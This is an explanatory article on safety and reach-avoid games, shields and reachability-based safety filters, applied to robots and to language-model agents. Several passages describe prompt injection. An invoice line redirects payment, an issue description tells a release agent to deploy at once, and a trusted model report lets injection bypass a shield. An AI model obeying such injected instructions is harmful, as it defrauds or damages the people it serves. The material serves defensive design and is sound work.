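# Reach-avoid games and safety games in the security analysis of AI agents

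## How a safety game and a reach-avoid game work

In a safety game, a defender tries to keep a system out of a set of bad states forever, while an attacker tries to force it into one. In a reach-avoid game, the defender wins only by bringing the system to a state that counts as finishing the task, without passing through a bad state on the way. In both games, the defender needs a plan that works against every sequence of moves the attacker could make, however unlikely.

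Computer scientists studied such games long before language models existed. Thomas (1995), in *On the synthesis of strategies in infinite games*, presented infinite two-person games as a natural framework for programs that run indefinitely and react to their surroundings, such as the controller of a lift. A winning strategy amounts to a correct program. Control engineers developed related games for aircraft and robots, and since 2025 researchers have applied the mathematics to software agents built on language models.

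### Agents that read hostile text

A language model on its own produces text. A tool-using agent is a program that lets such a model act. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a loop in which the system receives a goal from a person, splits it into smaller tasks, carries these out by calling tools or other programs, observes the results and revises its plan, repeating until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. People check on the agent far less often than it acts. For instance, an agent that handles a company's invoices reads the incoming mail, looks up suppliers and instructs the bank, perhaps dozens of times between human checks.

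Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in content an agent reads, so that the agent follows them. A fraudster might add a line to an invoice saying the supplier has a new bank account. Syed and colleagues explain that the attack works because current models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. The agent also cannot stop reading untrusted text, because its work involves web pages, emails and database records.

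Training has not solved the problem. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported in November on research in which training on more injection attacks made agents easier to hijack. A larger collection of attacks may just repeat the same one. The strength of a defence learned from examples depends on which attacks were collected. A designer who uses a game instead lists the moves available to the attacker and computes a defence against all of them. This works only if the list is correct.

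### States, moves and the controllable predecessor

A *state* is everything the game records about the system at one moment. For the invoice agent, it might include whether anyone has verified the invoice and whether a payment is waiting at the bank, but not the wording of the emails or the billions of numbers inside the language model. The *failure set*, F, contains the states the system must never enter. The *target set*, T, contains the states that count as finishing the task.

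Some moves belong to the defender. A *controllable action*, such as sending a payment to the bank, happens only if the defender allows it. An *uncontrollable event* is a move that the defender cannot refuse: a tool returns a result, a server fails, the bank clears a payment. In each round the defender picks an action and the attacker then picks one of the results which that action can have. Both players see the current state. (Games in which the attacker can hide something need other methods, which a later section takes up.)

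"Attacker" is a name for everything outside the defender's control, whether or not it is malicious. For example, the game treats the bank's clearing as if it always turned out in the worst possible way. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes this step as replacing probabilistic transitions with adversarial choices. The resulting guarantee holds however the environment behaves, but the game gives a one-in-a-million accident as much weight as a likely one.

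The mathematics rests on a single operation. For a set of states X, the *controllable predecessor* CPre(X) contains the states from which the defender can force the next state to lie in X:

CPre(X) = { s : some action available in s has all its possible results in X }

The order of "some" and "all" matters because the defender needs only one good action, but that action must be good against every response.

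Applying CPre over and over solves both games. For the safety game, start with all the states outside F. Remove each state in which the defender has no action that is sure to stay inside the set. A removal can leave some other state without a good action, so repeat until nothing changes:

X₀ = all states outside F
Xₙ₊₁ = Xₙ ∩ CPre(Xₙ)

The remaining states form the largest set X outside F with X ⊆ CPre(X). This set is the safety region, the winning region of the safety game. From any state in it, the defender has an action whose results all lie in the region, so the defender can stay there forever. The region also contains every state from which the defender can win. If a state is removed in round n, every action there has some result that was removed earlier or lies in F. The attacker can pick such a result each time and reach F in at most n moves.

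The states that drop out, together with F, form the backward reachable set, which contains every state from which the defender can no longer prevent entry into F. One can compute this set directly by starting from F and repeatedly adding states from which the attacker can force the play into the set built so far. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) calls it the attacker's "attractor" and proves that its complement is safe, because no attacker move leads out of the complement and the defender always has a move that stays in it. In games of continuous motion, a value function replaces the set. It assigns each state a number, which is zero or more exactly where the defender can win.

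The reach-avoid game runs in the opposite direction. Start with T, assuming it has no state in common with F, and let the set grow:

R₀ = T
Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ (the states of CPre(Rₙ) that lie outside F)

*Multi-Property Synthesis* (Weinhuber, Schnitzer and colleagues, 2026) uses this construction for tasks that have an end, without a separate failure set, and notes that it stops changing after at most as many rounds as there are states. (The paper writes F for the goal states, which is easy to misread.) The round in which a state is added equals the largest number of moves the defender needs to finish the task from that state.

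The safety computation shrinks a set of states, while the reach-avoid computation grows one, so a player who cycles through harmless states forever wins a safety game but not a reach-avoid game. The reach-avoid computation adds a state only once there is a finite route from it to T.

### A payment agent with six states

Consider an agent that has to deal with an invoice which may or may not be genuine.

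| State | Meaning | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | "queue" leads to 1; "verify" leads to 2 or 5, as the environment chooses |
| 1 | Payment queued | the bank's clearing leads to 3 or 4 |
| 2 | Invoice verified | "pay" leads to 3 |
| 3 | Paid correctly | nothing further |
| 4 | Paid to a fraudster (F) | nothing further |
| 5 | Handed to a human | nothing further |

The system stays in state 3, 4 or 5 once it reaches it. The defender has nothing left to decide in state 1, because clearing is an uncontrollable event.

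The safety computation starts with {0, 1, 2, 3, 5}. State 1 drops out because clearing may lead to 4. State 0 remains because "verify" leads to 2 or 5, which are both still in the set, although "queue" is no longer safe. State 2 remains because "pay" keeps the game in the set, and states 3 and 5 remain because they lead only to themselves. The safety region is therefore {0, 2, 3, 5}, and the backward reachable set is {1, 4}.

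The designer only has to stop the agent from choosing "queue" in state 0. State 1 is not itself a failure, because no money has moved yet. A filter that only checked whether the next state is in F would therefore allow "queue", and it could not prevent the failure one step later, because the bank clears the payment without the agent's permission. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) give the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to brake long before the edge, when a detector of abnormal conditions would not yet find anything wrong.

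In the reach-avoid game, the agent also has a goal, here T = {3}, a correct payment. The first round adds state 2, from which "pay" always leads to 3. The second round adds nothing, so the reach-avoid region is {2, 3}. State 0 is outside it because after "verify" the environment may pass the case to a human, and then the agent never pays. An agent in state 0 may well verify the invoice and pay it, but it cannot guarantee this.

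If handing the case to a human also counts as finishing, then T = {3, 5}. State 2 joins the region in the first round and state 0 joins in the second, so the region is {0, 2, 3, 5}. The agent needs at most two moves to reach T from the start.

Suppose the designer also gives the agent a "wait" action in state 0 that changes nothing. An agent that waits forever is useless, but it still wins the safety game because the rules don't penalise inaction. The same agent loses the reach-avoid game under either choice of T. This is why a count of blocked attacks is of little use in judging a defence without a count of completed tasks.

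The choice of T needs as much thought as the choice of F. Under T = {3, 5}, an agent wins even if it sends every invoice to a person, which may not be what the company wants. If the designer instead treats the task as done once a payment is queued, so that T = {1}, the winning region becomes {0, 1}. The agent can then win at once by queueing an unverified invoice, and the bank may pay the fraudster after the game ends, because the reach-avoid condition protects the system only until it reaches T. Choosing T inside the safety region avoids this problem, since the defender can then keep playing safely after the task ends.

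### Permissive strategies and the cost of solving a game

A strategy usually names one action for each situation, but a designer who wants to interfere as little as possible will prefer one that allows a set of actions and lets the agent choose among them. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, calls a winning strategy *maximally permissive* if it allows every course of play that any winning strategy allows. When the defender can win a safety game, exactly one such strategy exists, and it depends only on the current state. In each state of the safety region, it allows all and only the actions whose possible results all lie in the region.

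*Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) expresses the rule as a list of forbidden moves, those that lead out of the winning region. For the payment agent, the only forbidden move is "queue" in state 0.

Reach-avoid games generally have no single strategy that allows every winning plan and excludes every losing one. With T = {3, 5} and the extra "wait" action, waiting any finite number of times and then verifying wins. A memoryless strategy that allowed all these plans would have to allow "wait" every time, so it would also allow waiting forever, which loses. Adding memory does not help, because no finite limit on the waiting covers every winning plan. The designer therefore has to exclude some winning plans. Weinhuber and colleagues extract a strategy by choosing, in a state that joined in round n, an action whose results all joined by round n − 1, so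 every move brings the end nearer. This difficulty may help explain why so many shields enforce only safety and leave progress to the agent.

The standard method for solving a finite safety game works backwards from F. For each state, it counts the actions not yet found to risk a losing state. When one of an action's possible results turns out to be losing, the method removes that action from the count, and a state becomes losing when its count reaches zero. In the payment game, the only action in state 1 can lead to state 4, so state 1 becomes losing. "Queue" can lead to state 1, so the count for state 0 drops from two to one, and the method stops. The method handles each transition at most once, so its running time is proportional to the number of transitions. Cano Córdoba states the bound as the number of states times the number of actions, and credits the classical result to Thomas.

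The difficulty is the number of states. A game that records twenty yes-or-no facts, such as whether each of twenty approvals is still unused, has about a million states, and one that records forty has about a trillion. Some systems have infinitely many states, and *GenSys* (2021) presents a tool that runs the shrinking computation on logical formulas instead of lists of states. If the computation stops, the resulting region is correct and as large as possible, but on an infinite state space it may never stop.

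Designers therefore solve the game on an *abstraction*, which maps the full running system to a small set of states. Pranger and Könighofer keep only the features relevant to the safety property. The payment game is also an abstraction of this kind, and it leaves out a great deal of detail.

### From games to shields

A *shield* is a component that allows, blocks or replaces the actions another system proposes. The idea comes from hardware, where a chip design may be too complex to prove correct and may include parts from another company without source code. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) proposed leaving the design unchanged and attaching a small circuit to its outputs. The circuit enforces a few critical properties and changes an output only when necessary to enforce them.

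The paper's running example is a traffic-light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never have green together, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. The real controller may contain timers, car sensors and pedestrian buttons, but the rules can be expressed with only three safe states: green for the highway, green for the farm road, and red for both. The paper's tool produced the shield in a fraction of a second. A circuit that always showed red to both roads would also obey the three rules, so the paper excludes it by requiring *minimum interference* as well as correctness.

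A hardware shield must correct an output in the same time step, without halting the system or delaying an action to inspect it. The timing constraint is looser for shields around software agents, because they can usually delay a tool call briefly to check it.

Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Some of the actions it tries may be dangerous. Their worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The game that combines these rules with the behaviour of the tank has 602 states. Solving it produces a limit that the rules don't state, which is that the valve must not be opened when the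 level is above 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, so in the worst case a tank at 93 litres reaches 99, while one at 94 reaches 100.

A shield can be placed before or after the learner. A *preemptive* shield comes before the learner and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield comes after the learner and replaces only its unsafe choices with safe ones. The post-posed version works even if the agent's behaviour is fixed and the agent has no information about the shield, so it suits developers who use another company's language model and cannot retrain it.

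Two proofs in the paper establish what such a shield guarantees. The proof of minimal interference takes any action the shield removes and constructs an environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far. In that environment, the removed action carries some probability of a later violation, whatever the learner does next. No shield using the same abstraction could therefore safely allow the action, though one using a finer abstraction might. For example, if the payment game recorded which bank accounts the company has paid for years, "queue" might be harmless for those accounts. A coarse abstraction therefore causes unnecessary refusals.

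The proof of correctness covers only environments that conform to the abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore count a play as won for the defender whenever the environment does something the abstraction excludes. The system can still enter a failure state, but only after the environment has done so. For a water tank, avoiding this is a matter of careful measurement. The problem is more serious with a hostile opponent, because an attacker would look for moves missing from the abstraction.

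Most of the work now also goes into building the abstraction. Pranger and Könighofer released a Python library that computes shields and attaches them to standard learning environments, and they say the main thing users must still supply is a model of the environment. The user also writes a translation function that turns each observation into a state of the game. For an invoice agent, this function would decide when "invoice verified" becomes true. If it relied on the language model's report that the invoice was verified, an injected instruction could move the game to state 2 without any verification, and the shield would then allow the payment.

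### Who plays against whom

In the payment game, the agent is the defender and everything else is the attacker. Alshiekh and colleagues use the same setup, in which the environment chooses the next observation and the system chooses the next action. The solution shows what an agent could achieve if it took only allowed actions. This setup naturally suits a learning robot, which makes mistakes but has no attacker inside it.

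Bloem and colleagues assign the moves differently. They want a *generic shield*, one that works for any design, so they cannot assume anything about the design's outputs. In their game, the attacker chooses both the environment's inputs and the design's outputs, and the defender chooses only the shield's corrected output. For a language-model agent, this means treating the model's proposals as hostile. The assumption fits prompt injection well, because a successful injection in effect lets the attacker choose the proposals, and the shield does not need to detect the injection.

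Bloem and colleagues assume that violations are rare, an assumption that does not carry over from hardware to AI agents. When the design makes a move that leaves the winning region, their shield may alter the design's outputs for at most k consecutive steps. If a second violation falls within this recovery period, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer tries to keep its changes small. A hijacked model may propose one violation after another, in which case the shield would still ensure safety but would do little to keep its changes small.

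When the model is treated as an attacker, the order of moves can also decide the outcome. Under CPre, as defined above, the defender commits before the attacker responds, while in the game of Bloem and colleagues the shield sees the attacker's move before it answers. They give an example with one input bit and one output bit. If the output differs from the input, the system moves to a second state, where the input alone decides whether a failure follows. A shield that sees the input can copy it and stay safe forever, but one that had to commit first would lose, because the attacker would choose the opposite bit and then trigger the failure. A shield around tool calls falls between these two cases, because it sees the model's proposal before it decides but must decide before the tool's result arrives.

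Whether it matters that the model is hostile rather than cooperative depends on what the shield can do. If the shield can replace any proposal with any action available in the current state, a hostile model has no power over the outcome, and the winning regions are the same as for a cooperative agent. If the shield can only admit or refuse proposals, and a refusal leaves the state unchanged, the safety region in the payment game is still {0, 2, 3, 5}, since the shield can refuse "queue" as often as the model proposes it. The reach-avoid region for T = {3, 5}, however, shrinks to {2, 3, 5}. State 2 stays in the region because "pay" is the only action the model can propose there. State 0 drops out because a hijacked model can keep proposing "queue" instead of "verify", so that the invoice is never paid. A shield that replaces "queue" with "verify" wins from state 0 again, but the designer then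 has to supply a working "verify" call with the right invoice and supplier, without relying on the model for those details.

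## Collision avoidance: reach-avoid games in continuous motion

The position and speed of a car or an aircraft change continuously, so it has infinitely many states, and there is no next state to which the controllable predecessor could apply. The theory for such systems grew out of pursuit problems. In 1951 Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, posed the problem of a driver in a fast car with a wide turning circle who tries to run down a slow but nimble pedestrian. The goal is to find the starting positions from which the driver can guarantee a hit and those from which the pedestrian can dodge forever. For the pedestrian this is a safety game in which F contains every position where the car hits them. Isaacs called such problems differential games, because differential equations describe how the players move.

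Few differential games are simple enough to solve by hand. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, gave a general numerical method. They proved that the backward reachable set consists of the states where the solution of a particular partial differential equation is negative, and they implemented an algorithm to compute this set. In their test case, two aircraft fly at the same altitude, and one tries to cause a collision while the other tries to avoid it.

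A real flight has to reach its destination as well as stay clear of other aircraft, but that game only covers staying clear. *Hamilton-Jacobi formulation for reach-avoid differential games* (Margellos and Lygeros, 2009) therefore treats an air traffic management problem as a reach-avoid game, with the wind as the attacker. Two aircraft must each pass through a "target window", a region of space, at a set time without coming into conflict with each other.

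### A car braking before an obstacle

A car is driving straight at an obstacle. Its state consists of its distance y to the obstacle and its speed v. The defender chooses how hard to brake, up to a = 8 m/s². The attacker chooses how hard to push the car forward, up to b = 2 m/s², which might represent a downhill slope or worn brakes. F contains the states in which y is below zero.

The attacker does best by pushing as hard as possible throughout, and the defender's best reply is to brake fully throughout. The car then slows at a − b = 6 m/s² and covers v²/(2(a − b)) before it stops. The safety region therefore contains the states with

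y ≥ v² / (2(a − b))

At 20 m/s the car needs 400/12 = 33.3 m. With no attacker it would need 400/16 = 25 m.

Suppose the car is 30 m from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s. On a level road with good brakes, it can stop with 5 m to spare. Against the full push, it hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s even if the driver brakes as hard as possible. The car is therefore in the backward reachable set before it hits anything.

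A shield must act at the boundary of the safety region. At 40 m it can leave the pedals to the driver, but at 33.3 m only full braking is sure to keep the car inside the region, so the shield has to take over. Taking over earlier would interfere unnecessarily, and waiting any longer would let the attacker force a crash.

A real shield also needs time to react. If it checks the state ten times a second, the attacker can push the car for 0.1 s between checks before the shield responds. In that time the car covers 2 m and speeds up to 20.2 m/s, and it then needs 34 m to stop. This shield must therefore intervene at about 36 m.

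The answer also depends on the assumed limit b. If the push can reach 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m. If the push can be as strong as the brakes, no distance is enough.

### Margins and the reach-avoid payoff

The continuous theory measures how safe a state is with a *margin function*. The safety margin g(x) is negative when the state x lies in F and zero or more elsewhere. For the car, g is simply the distance y. The value function of the safety game gives the smallest margin that will occur from a state onwards if both players play as well as possible. For the car it is

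V(y, v) = y − v² / (2(a − b))

This is the distance left once the car has stopped. At 20 m/s it is 6.7 m for a car that starts 40 m away and −3.3 m for one that starts 30 m away.

A reach-avoid game needs a second margin, ℓ(x), which is zero or more when x lies in T and negative elsewhere. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *MAGICS*, define the payoff of a trajectory as

J = max over arrival times τ of min{ ℓ(x at τ), min over times s ≤ τ of g(x at s) }

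Each possible arrival time gets a score, the smaller of the target margin at that time and the worst safety margin up to then. The payoff J is the highest of these scores. For example, a robot that passes 0.4 m from a wall and ends 1.5 m inside its goal area has a payoff of 0.4. If it cuts 0.1 m into the wall's safety zone on the way, every later arrival scores at most −0.1, however far inside the goal area the robot ends. The defender tries to maximize J, and the attacker tries to minimize it.

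As in the payment game, the protection ends when the system reaches the target. Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert (2026), in *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions*, use drug dosing to show why this matters. A drug may reach its therapeutic target in the blood and then accumulate in the kidneys until it becomes toxic. To prevent this, they replace the target margin ℓ with the smaller of ℓ and the value of the safety game, which is the continuous form of choosing T inside the safety region. They proved that this gives the exact value even against an attacker.

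If a system must visit two places in either order, a controller with no opponent can solve the problem for each order and choose the better one. This is another shortcut that fails once there is an attacker. Hirsch and colleagues construct a game in which the attacker can dictate the order but cannot prevent either visit, so the defender can always complete the task but cannot guarantee either order in advance.

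### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation

The equation for V is easiest to read in discrete time. Let u be the defender's control, w the attacker's, and next(x, u, w) the state one time step later. Wang and colleagues state the reach-avoid equation as

V(x) = min{ g(x), max{ ℓ(x), max over u of min over w of V(next(x, u, w)) } }

The innermost part is the value of playing on. The max with ℓ(x) lets the defender stop if the current target margin is better than that value. The min with g(x) applies because later success cannot undo a failure now. This is the same computation as the growing set in the finite reach-avoid game, except that each state gets a number instead of being in or out of the set.

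As the time step shrinks to zero, the difference between V now and V a moment later becomes a rate of change. If f(x, u, w) is the velocity of the state and ∇V is the slope of V in each direction, the safety game alone gives

min{ g(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w) } = 0

with V = g at the end of the time horizon. The value can never exceed the present margin. Wherever it lies below the present margin, the worst moment is still to come, and V stays constant along the path while both players play their best. For the reach-avoid game, Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *Control Synthesis for Multiple Reach-Avoid Tasks via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, give

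min{ g(x) − V, max{ ℓ(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w) } } = 0

where V ends as the smaller of ℓ and g.

The braking car satisfies the safety equation. At 20 m/s, each extra metre of distance raises V by 1 m, and each extra metre per second of speed lowers it by 3.33 m. The car loses 20 m of distance each second, which lowers V by 20 m. Full braking against the full push reduces its speed by 6 m/s each second, which raises V by 6 × 3.33 = 20 m, so V stays constant. If the driver coasts instead, V falls by 26.7 m per second.

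V can have kinks, where it has no slope, so mathematicians use a generalised notion, the *viscosity solution*, which still identifies the right function. Before Margellos and Lygeros, methods for games with both a target and a failure set used either two coupled equations or one equation with jumps in it, which caused numerical trouble. They found a formulation in which everything is continuous. To handle arrival at any time before the deadline, they gave the defender an extra control between 0 and 1 that multiplies all motion in the model. A defender who reaches T can set it to zero and freeze the system there, so "arrive at some time" becomes "be in T at the deadline". Mitchell (2004) had given the attacker a similar control, so that a trajectory that enters F still counts as a failure if it would later leave.

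### Which player sees the other's move

In the expression "max over u of min over w", the attacker chooses w after seeing u. Continuous time has no turns, so the theory expresses this order through *non-anticipative strategies*. Such a strategy maps the defender's whole control signal to an attacker's signal. If two control signals agree up to some moment, the attacker's responses to them must also agree up to that moment. The attacker can therefore react to the defender's present control but not to future ones.

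The order makes no difference for the braking car, because the push adds to the braking. It matters, as in the one-bit game of Bloem and colleagues, when the attacker can reverse the effect of a control, for example by swapping left and right in the steering. The Intent Lab, a robotics group at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that the attacker's advantage disappears when the two controls affect the motion separately, and otherwise makes the set of unsafe states slightly larger.

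Margellos and Lygeros chose the opposite order, in which the defender's strategy responds to the wind, so their result holds for a pilot who knows the wind at each instant. Where wind only adds to an aircraft's velocity, this assumption doesn't change the result. In other systems, a designer who cannot measure the disturbance should let the attacker move second, because a defender who wins when moving first also wins when moving second.

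### The cost of a grid

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the field, attributes much of the method's appeal to numerical tools that solve these equations. The standard tools store V at the points of a grid and work backwards in time. With 100 points along each axis, the grid for the braking car has 10,000 points. The grid for two aircraft has a million if the state records only their relative position and heading. Recording each aircraft's own position and heading takes six axes and 10¹² points, which fill 8 terabytes at eight bytes each.

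This exponential growth is the *curse of dimensionality*. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, report that engineers have used grid methods on systems with at most six dimensions. A grid for a four-legged robot whose state has 36 numbers would need 10⁷² points.

### Learning the value function

*Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Fisac et al., 2019) replaces the grid with a neural network that learns V from experience. The network estimates V for a state, and the learning algorithm adjusts that estimate towards the value computed from the equation and an observed step.

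The plain safety equation does not suit this procedure, because it has too many solutions. A car parked 5 m from a wall stays there, so its equation reads V = min{5, V}, which every number up to 5 satisfies. A learner that started from a wrong guess could keep it forever. Fisac and colleagues therefore added a discount factor γ, slightly below 1. Without an attacker, and with g for the safety margin, the form that Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, take over from them is

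V(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over u of V(next(x, u)) }

For the parked car, the only solution is now V = 5. In general, applying the right-hand side to any two guesses for V shrinks the largest gap between them, because taking a minimum or a maximum cannot increase the gap and multiplying by γ reduces it. The update is therefore a *contraction*, and repeating it from any starting guess leads to the same answer. With γ = 0.98, an initial error of 10 m falls below 0.1 m after 228 rounds.

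Discounting changes the computed value as well as the speed of convergence. Suppose a state has a margin of 10 m now but leads inevitably to one with a margin of −1 m, where the system stays. The true value is −1. With γ = 0.98 the discounted value is −0.78, which still has the right sign, but with γ = 0.9 it is +0.1, so the state is wrongly classified as safe. Designers therefore move γ towards 1, which slows learning.

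Hsu and colleagues (2021) extended the approach to reach-avoid problems with the equation

V(x) = (1 − γ) min{ ℓ(x), g(x) } + γ min{ g(x), max{ ℓ(x), max over u of V(next(x, u)) } }

In reach-avoid games, discounting causes the opposite error to the one it causes in safety games. It treats the game as if it might end at any moment, which helps the defender in a safety game but hurts a defender who has yet to reach the target. An exact solution of the discounted reach-avoid equation may therefore reject some winning states, but it never accepts a losing one. Ganai and colleagues report that the safety method worked on systems with up to 18 dimensions and the reach-avoid method on systems with up to six, both without an attacker.

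### Training against an attacker

To include an attacker, a designer restores the min over w and usually trains a second network to choose w. The ISAACS method (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2023) trains the two players together. This training can be unstable because each player keeps changing while the other learns.

*MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues, 2025) trains one network for V and derives both players' moves from its slope, instead of using a separate network for each player. To correct the network, it simulates many control sequences for one player against an opponent who follows the current V, keeps the best sequence, and swaps the roles. In one experiment, a simulated quadrotor with 13 state variables flew at high speed towards a pillar while worst-case wind pushed and twisted it. MADR kept it safe in 98.9% of 100,000 trajectories, and ISAACS in 86.6%.

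They also tested the method on a pursuit game with six state variables, which is small enough to solve on a grid. In the grid solution, the backward reachable set filled 7.51% of the region they examined. MADR's estimate was 7.82%, which errs on the safe side, and ISAACS's was 0.37%, which misses nearly all the dangerous states. They then started 100 chases from states just inside the safety region, with the grid solution controlling the pursuer. The pursuer caught the MADR evader in 17 chases, the ISAACS evader in 60, and an evader that followed the grid solution in 10. In theory an evader can escape from all these states, so small numerical errors probably decide the outcome this close to the boundary.

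Wang and colleagues address the instability of training with a procedure that they proved converges to an equilibrium between the two players if it starts close enough to that equilibrium. They trained a four-legged robot in simulation against pulls of up to 50 N, and the real robot then stayed upright for 25 seconds while a person tugged at it with peak forces above 120 N. A robot trained with ISAACS fell under a smaller peak force. However, the convergence proof does not establish that the trained robot is safe.

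### Safety filters on learned states

All these methods require someone to write down the state and the margin. When a robot lifts an open bag of sweets, it is hard to write an equation for when the sweets will spill. Nakamura and colleagues therefore use a *world model*, a network that predicts what the robot will observe after each action, to supply the state. It compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the *latent state*. A classifier trained on labelled images gives the margin, and they apply the discounted safety equation entirely to the model's predictions. They call the resulting shield a *latent safety filter*.

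They first tested the filter on a simulated car that must avoid a round obstacle, a problem whose true answer can be computed on a grid. Using only images and the car's heading, the filter kept the car safe from 240 of 250 starting states where safety was possible. A learned filter with access to the true state did so from 246. In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share of runs in which a block toppled from 36% to 20% and raised the share of successful lifts from 64% to 80%. In one unsafe run, the value function was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier didn't detect the failure until step 28, when they had fallen.

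When a real robot arm picked up a bag of sweets using a policy trained on unsafe grasps, the filter cut spills by 63.6%. The test compared 15 grasps with the filter and 15 without it, and the arm still spilled sweets in about a quarter of the filtered runs.

Nakamura and colleagues point out that even a perfect solution would assure safety only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. When they trained the world model on data from a car that never turned right, the filter treated every state that required a right turn as unsafe. That error made the filter too cautious, but a world model trained on data without a particular hazard could make a filter too permissive. Their equation also averages over the world model's predictions instead of taking the worst one, so it does not represent an attacker.

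Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, tried to make such a filter follow rules written in plain language, such as an instruction to avoid the milk box. In a task of moving a block past obstacles, the filter lowered the collision rate from 76% to 46%, but the success rate fell from 100% to 40%. With exact object positions instead of images, the collision rate was also 46%, so better vision alone would not have solved the problem. They also asked eleven vision-language models to judge from images whether a rule had been broken, and the most accurate model overall caught only 56.4% of the failures. (ReGuard, a guardrail for text that a later section describes, applies the same reachability method to language-model agents.)

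### What calibration restores

An exact value function has the correct sign in every state, and from every state with V ≥ 0 the defender has a control that keeps V at zero or more. A neural network approximation guarantees neither property. It may assign a positive value to a state from which the defender cannot guarantee safety. It may also lead the system into a state where its value is nonnegative but every control makes that value negative. Testing on many trajectories estimates how often these errors occur under the test conditions, but an attacker can search for the states that cause them. Teoh and colleagues leave error bounds and formal safety guarantees to future work.

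*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that uses the past errors of any predictor to put an error bar around its output. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies an adaptive version to a latent safety filter. After each step, the filter compares the value it predicted for the chosen action with the value it computes from the new observation. It records by how much its predictions were too optimistic and subtracts a buffer from the next prediction. The buffer grows when errors occur more often than a chosen rate α and shrinks otherwise. If the prediction minus the buffer falls below a threshold, the filter takes control from the task policy.

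The experiment compared the policies over 25 runs of 1,000 steps each in a simulated driving task with obstacles. A step counted as unsafe if the learned value was negative.

| Policy | Unsafe steps per run | Goals reached per run |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 287.2 | 5.92 |
| Filter with a fixed threshold | 140.1 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive filter, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 0.80 |

The car took far fewer unsafe steps with the adaptive filter than with the fixed one and reached modestly fewer goals, but with either filter it lost most of the progress it made without one.

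Huriot and colleagues proved that, in the long run, the filter's lower bound on the next learned value fails in at most a fraction α of steps. With an adaptation rate of 0.05 and a starting error rate of 0.2, the share of errors after 1,000 steps is already within 1.7 percentage points of a target of 0.2. They call this a soft guarantee. It concerns the learned value, not actual collisions, and it does not certify that the backup policy is safe. It also limits only how often errors occur, so an attacker who can influence their timing could cause one when the car is closest to an obstacle.

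## A software release agent under a synthesised supervisor

Learned safety filters lack exact guarantees because cars and robot arms have too many states for an exact solution to be computed. The consequential actions of a software agent, such as starting a deployment, are separate events that a designer can often describe with a few dozen states, which is few enough to compute an exact solution.

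Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, compute a supervisor for an agent that releases software. The agent plans a patch, runs tests and a security scan, asks a person for approval and deploys the new version. An attacker may have hidden an instruction in the issue description the agent reads, telling it to deploy immediately. If the language model obeys and nothing else checks the call, the release goes live and nobody can undo it. Gu and Zhu place a shield between the model and its tools, and they treat the model's proposals and events outside the agent as the attacker's moves.

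### Supervisory control

Their method comes from *supervisory control*, a theory of systems that change through separate events, such as production lines. The control engineers Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham published it in 1987. The uncontrolled system, or *plant*, generates events by itself. A *supervisor*, the theory's name for a shield, observes them and may disable only the controllable ones.

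*Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) explains the theory with a coffee machine. After a customer presses the button, the machine can grind, brew and pour in any order. The rules allow two recipes: one grinding step followed by two brewing steps, or two grinding steps followed by three brewing steps. The supervisor cannot prevent the customer from pressing the button, but after the press it disables brewing and pouring. After one grinding step, it allows either a second grinding step or brewing, so the machine's choice determines the recipe. After a second grinding step, it disables grinding. It enables pouring only when a recipe is complete.

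The supervisor never starts an action itself. Ehlers and colleagues compare supervisors to parents, who can rule out options but cannot make things happen. A shield that can only admit or refuse a model's proposals has the same limitation.

Disabling everything would be safe, but the system would do nothing useful. The designer therefore marks certain states as finished, which form the target set T, and requires the supervisor to be *nonblocking*, meaning that from every state the system can reach under supervision, some sequence of allowed events leads to T.

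Nonblocking is a weaker condition than a reach-avoid win because it requires only that completion remain possible, not that the defender can force it. In the payment game, a supervisor that always allows "wait" is nonblocking, because the agent can still verify the invoice later, even if it never does. *Games for Efficient Supervisor Synthesis*, by Hausmann, Jha and Piterman, translates the nonblocking condition into an ordinary two-player game. In that game the environment can interrupt with uncontrollable events at any time, and the supervisor also wins if the interruptions never end. If they do end, the supervisor chooses every later event, including those that normally belong to the environment. A nonblocking supervisor can therefore finish the task if the environment eventually cooperates.

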